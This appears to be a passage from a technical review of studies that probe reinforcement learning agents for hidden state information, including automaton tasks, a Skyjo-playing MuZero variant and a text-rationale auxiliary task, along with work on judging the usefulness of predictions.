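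The best achievable success rate can be calculated exactly. With r steps left in state q, and q′ the state that symbol a leads to, it is

V(q, r) = 0.5 × maxₐ V(q′, r−1) + 0.5 × averageₐ V(q′, r−1)

In the parity task, an agent that has kept count always succeeds when it controls the last symbol and succeeds half the time when it does not. Its overall success rate is 75%, which is the best possible. Random play succeeds 50% of the time, or 67% of the best rate.

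Allchin trained a linear probe to identify the true state from the features that the policy network uses to choose actions. A separate check showed that the same kind of recurrent network could track the state perfectly when trained to do so. A failed probe is therefore much more informative, because the failure can't be explained by the network being too small or of the wrong kind.

Agents trained with A2C on the parity task reached 66% of the best reward rate, and the probe was one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common state. Agents trained with PPO, a stronger method, reached about 80% of the best rate, and the probe beat the same baseline by 13 to 20 points.

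Allchin then generated 153 new automata. In 103 of them, as in the parity machine, no symbol sends two different states to the same successor, so two different states stay different after any shared sequence of symbols. The probe recovered less than half of the possible improvement over always guessing the most common state on 86 of these 103 automata, and on 20 of the other 50. One possible reason is that, in the parity machine, a single random symbol makes an even and an odd count equally likely at the end, so the final reward gives little information about earlier actions.

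A nonlinear probe confirmed 103 of the 106 failures, so the weakness of linear probes does not explain them. An agent may also visit some states more than others, which changes how hard they are to tell apart. To check for this, a linear probe used data from random play instead of the agent's own behaviour, and 102 failures remained.

A successful probe did not guarantee good play. In a task where the sequence had to end with 1000, the probe beat the baseline by 62 points, but the agent earned only 41% of the best rate. In a similar task, Allchin edited the network's activations along the direction the probe associated with the state. In two of five training runs, this edit changed the action as predicted no more often than a random edit did. In the other three, it did so more often, in up to 47% of cases. Information that is easy to read in several agents can therefore affect the actions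 of only some of them.

### When an auxiliary prediction makes the state readable

The automata also show when an auxiliary prediction helps. In one task, the symbols form a binary number, and the hidden state is its remainder after division by 5. Allchin gave the agent one extra symbol per step, which identified the current state with probability β and was random noise otherwise. Some agents also had to predict the extra symbol before seeing it.

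| Extra symbol | Does the agent predict it? | Share of the best success rate | Probe accuracy above baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always noise (β = 0) | Yes | 0.50 | 14 points |
| Informative 10% of the time (β = 0.1) | No | 0.90 | 38 points |
| Informative 10% of the time (β = 0.1) | Yes | 0.93 | 47 points |

The result in the last row is 33 points better than in the first. The middle row shows that 24 of those points came from seeing the more informative symbol, and the other 9 came from learning to predict it. On sequences longer than those in training, learning to predict the symbol also raised the success rate from 0.61 to 0.80 of the best.

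Predicting the ordinary symbols added nothing in two easier tasks. Even a loss that trained the network to identify the true state hardly helped with counters of two or three states, because PPO had already learned most of the state information that the probe could decode. With 11 states, that loss raised the success rate by 0.43 of the best rate. A prediction therefore seems to help most when its target carries information about the state that the network has not learned from reward alone.

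For DiscoRL, the equivalent of the middle row is an agent with the same observations, trained without the losses on y and z. Probing its shared layers would show how much information about future events they contain without those losses. Luo's runs without the auxiliary losses produced agents that are nearly suitable for this test, but Luo measured only their scores.

The task also shows that a network can encode the state exactly and still seem to have learned almost nothing, if it is judged by the accuracy or confidence of its predictions. Suppose there are five possible extra symbols and the network encodes the true state exactly. With β = 0.1, its best prediction gives 28% to the symbol for that state and 18% to each of the others. The most likely symbol is wrong 72% of the time, and the entropy is 99% of the maximum.

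### Hidden cards in SkyNet

Haile (2026), in *SkyNet*, looked for information about hidden cards in an agent that plays Skyjo. Each player has 12 cards, most of which start face down, hidden even from their owner, and the lowest total wins. The agent, also called SkyNet, is a version of MuZero, a Google DeepMind agent that plans with a learned model of its environment. SkyNet adds two outputs, which predict the winner and the final ranking, and labels in its internal state for whose perspective to take, whose turn it is and how many players there are. At its best checkpoint, it won 75.3% of 1,000 games against ordinary MuZero.

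Haile collected internal states from 44,179 decisions in 150 games and probed them with ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights. The three versions probed were MuZero's state, SkyNet's state before the labels and SkyNet's state after the labels. Only the last gave a positive R² for both sums of face-down cards.

| Quantity | R² from MuZero | R² from SkyNet after the labels |
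|---|---|---|
| Number of face-down cards | 0.748 | 0.845 |
| Sum of visible cards | 0.477 | 0.539 |
| Sum of the player's own face-down cards | Not positive | 0.076 |
| Sum of the opponent's face-down cards | Not positive | 0.168 |

An R² of 0.168 means the probe's typical error is about 9% smaller than if it always predicted the average. For an R² of 0.076, the error is 4% smaller. Haile concludes that the additional outputs encourage the network to keep traces of hidden information that MuZero discards, but the probe results support this only weakly.

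SkyNet computes the labelled state from the unlabelled state and the labels alone, so the labelled state cannot contain more information about the cards. The labels may just have let the probe identify which cards counted as the player's own, or put existing information into a form that a linear probe could use.

A probe can also predict the sum of the hidden cards from how many there are, without any information about their individual values. The average card in the deck is worth 5.07, so ten face-down cards have a much higher expected sum than two. If the number of face-down cards is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, that number alone predicts their sum with an R² of about 0.74. The probes therefore needed a baseline that used only public information, such as this count.

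Because such a strong predictor was available, the low scores suggest a problem with the probes. A probe that ignored its input and always guessed the training average would usually have an R² close to zero. For the difference between the players' true scores, MuZero's probe had an R² of −1.062 and SkyNet's −0.334, so both did worse than guessing the average. The probes probably overfitted, since each state has 512 numbers and the decisions come from only 150 games. A strongly negative R² shows that a probe failed to generalise, but it is poor evidence that the information is missing.

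Haile tested the labels more directly by switching them off in the trained agent. The complete agent won 81.1% of 1,000 games against the altered one, so its play depends on the labels. But the altered agent received a kind of input that was absent from its training, and no experiment trained agents with only the labels or only the additional outputs. We therefore cannot tell how much the labels or the outputs contributed to SkyNet's advantage over MuZero.

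### An agent that describes its situation in words

*State Trace Rationale as Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (Nasir, James and colleagues, 2026) introduces STRAT, a method that trains an agent to predict a short, human-readable text about its position, goal, current subgoal, last action and inventory. The simulator supplies the correct text during training, but the policy never receives it. The text has 90 tokens (words, numbers and punctuation marks), of which 24 vary and the rest belong to a fixed template.

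The agents played 60 grid-world tasks with a single reward at the end, and each configuration had ten training runs. The researchers compared STRAT with the same agent trained by PPO alone.

| Type of task | Result |
|---|---|
| The goal object is already on the grid | Both did well |
| The agent must make the object, then reach or hold it | STRAT did better on all 15 tasks |
| The agent must make an object and put it beside another | STRAT did better on 40% of tasks; both failed on the rest |
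| The agent must also line up objects to make something | Both failed |

Nasir and colleagues describe the text as a readable account of what the agent believes, but they do not report how often the text was right. A simple accuracy figure could mislead, because an output that got every template token right and every varying token wrong would still be 73% accurate.

Even a correct goal line may reveal little, because each task has one fixed goal and an agent that trains on a single task can learn to output the line by rote. The progress line describes the last action as "closer" or "farther" according to whether the agent's own value estimate rose or fell. If the agent steps towards its goal and the estimate drops, the correct output is "farther". The line is therefore trained to report a change in value, although its wording suggests distance. Training it on measured distance instead made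 little difference to performance, so the mismatch would not have shown up in the scores.

The text also has no direct effect on the agent's actions. The policy and the text output both take input from the shared layers, but they may use different features. To test whether the policy relies on the subgoal named in the text, an experimenter would have to edit the shared layers so that the text names another subgoal, then see whether the agent's actions change.

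Nasir and colleagues examined the shared layers by measuring how quickly a probe learns from them. They retrained the probe on growing amounts of data and counted how many bits it would take to transmit each new batch of labels given the probe's predictions. Transmitting 1,000 yes-or-no labels takes 1,000 bits if the probe guesses blindly. A probe that soon predicts well might need 250, while one that reaches the same accuracy only near the end would need far more. By this measure, whether the target was in view became easier to read from STRAT's layers during training, but not from the PPO agent's.

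Part of this difference may come from success at the task. Agents that solve a task see different situations from agents that wander. Nasir and colleagues note that another of their measures, the number of independent directions in the layers, also rises when an agent learns to finish the task. Probing both agents on the same random play, as Allchin did, would remove the difference in experience.

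### Reading the prediction or the network behind it

All three studies trained an agent to predict one thing and then probed something else.

| Study | What the agent learned to predict | What the probes read |
|---|---|---|
| Allchin | The next extra symbol | Features used by the policy |
| Haile | The winner and the final ranking | The internal state used for planning |
| Nasir and colleagues | A text about the agent's situation | Shared layers, and the encoding of each observation |

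Auxiliary predictions "indirectly shape representations", as Echchahed and Castro put it, so probing the network is a sensible way to see their effect, but it doesn't show what the predictions themselves contain. Suppose an output layer computes its logits as Wh, where h is the last shared layer and W is a matrix of weights. A linear probe of the logits with weights u computes u·(Wh), which equals (Wᵀu)·h, so some linear probe of h does exactly as well. The reverse is false because W may discard much of h, so a probe of h can find information that never reaches the logits.

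Oh and colleagues probed the prediction vectors themselves in both LPG and DiscoRL to find out what the vectors contain.

### Can an accurate prediction be useless?

Kearney, Koop and Pilarski (2020) explain in *What's a good prediction?* that comparing a prediction with its target doesn't show how useful the prediction is to the agent, since an accurate prediction may be useless and a less accurate one may be valuable.

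Suppose a robot alternates between touching a wall for ten steps and moving freely for ten steps. One output is supposed to predict whether the robot will be touching the wall at the next step, but it repeats the current touch signal. It is wrong twice in every 20 steps, so its mean squared error is 0.10. Another output gives 0.6 whenever the robot will be touching the wall at the next step and 0.4 otherwise. Its error is higher, at 0.16, but only this output changes before the robot hits the wall.

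Kearney and colleagues found the same problem in a room in Minecraft. They trained two predictions of whether the agent would touch something if it reached out. One used the pixels in view, while the other had a single constant input, so it could only follow recent touches. The second had the lower error on a standard measure. The researchers then used each as the basis for further predictions of whether there was a wall to the left or right. Those that relied on the second went badly wrong, and one indicated a wall on the left even as the agent turned away from it.

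The second output was also easy to misdescribe. *When is a Prediction Knowledge? (2019)* distinguishes settings that define what a prediction is about from settings that control how the agent learns it. Both touch outputs had the same defining settings, so both were officially predictions of touch. Those settings fix the correct answer, but the trained output may still follow something else.

*Making Meaning (2019)* argues that general value functions have no meaning independent of other processes. It holds that a sign needs sensation, perception and generality, and that a general value function lacks generality. If this is right, knowing a prediction's target is not enough to tell what the prediction means to the agent. One also has to look at how the agent uses it.

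But these are objections to using error as the only test. The room was simple enough that the researchers knew where the walls were, so they could see that the touch output was failing. This is a reason to test inspection methods where the truth is known. A stated prediction target also remains useful to people. *Prediction, Knowledge, and Explainability* (Kearney, Günther and Pilarski, 2022) explores general value functions as a form of explainable AI.

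Other measures can supplement error. In the Minecraft room, Kearney, Koop and Pilarski let the agent learn a separate step size for each input feature. If a feature has a large weight and a small step size, the prediction depends on it and its weight no longer needs adjusting. Dividing the weights by the step sizes separated the useful touch output from the useless one, even though the useless one had the lower error. Rafiee, Ghiassian and colleagues (2022), in *Auxiliary task discovery through generate-and-test*, instead judge an auxiliary task by how useful its features are for the main task. Their agent keeps generating new tasks and retains the most useful ones. It learned significantly better than agents with random auxiliary tasks or no auxiliary tasks.

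Unlike the touch output, learned prediction vectors are selected for usefulness through meta-training, which doesn't specify what they represent. A measure of reliance could still narrow the search for their meaning by showing which entries of y have almost no weight in the small network φ.
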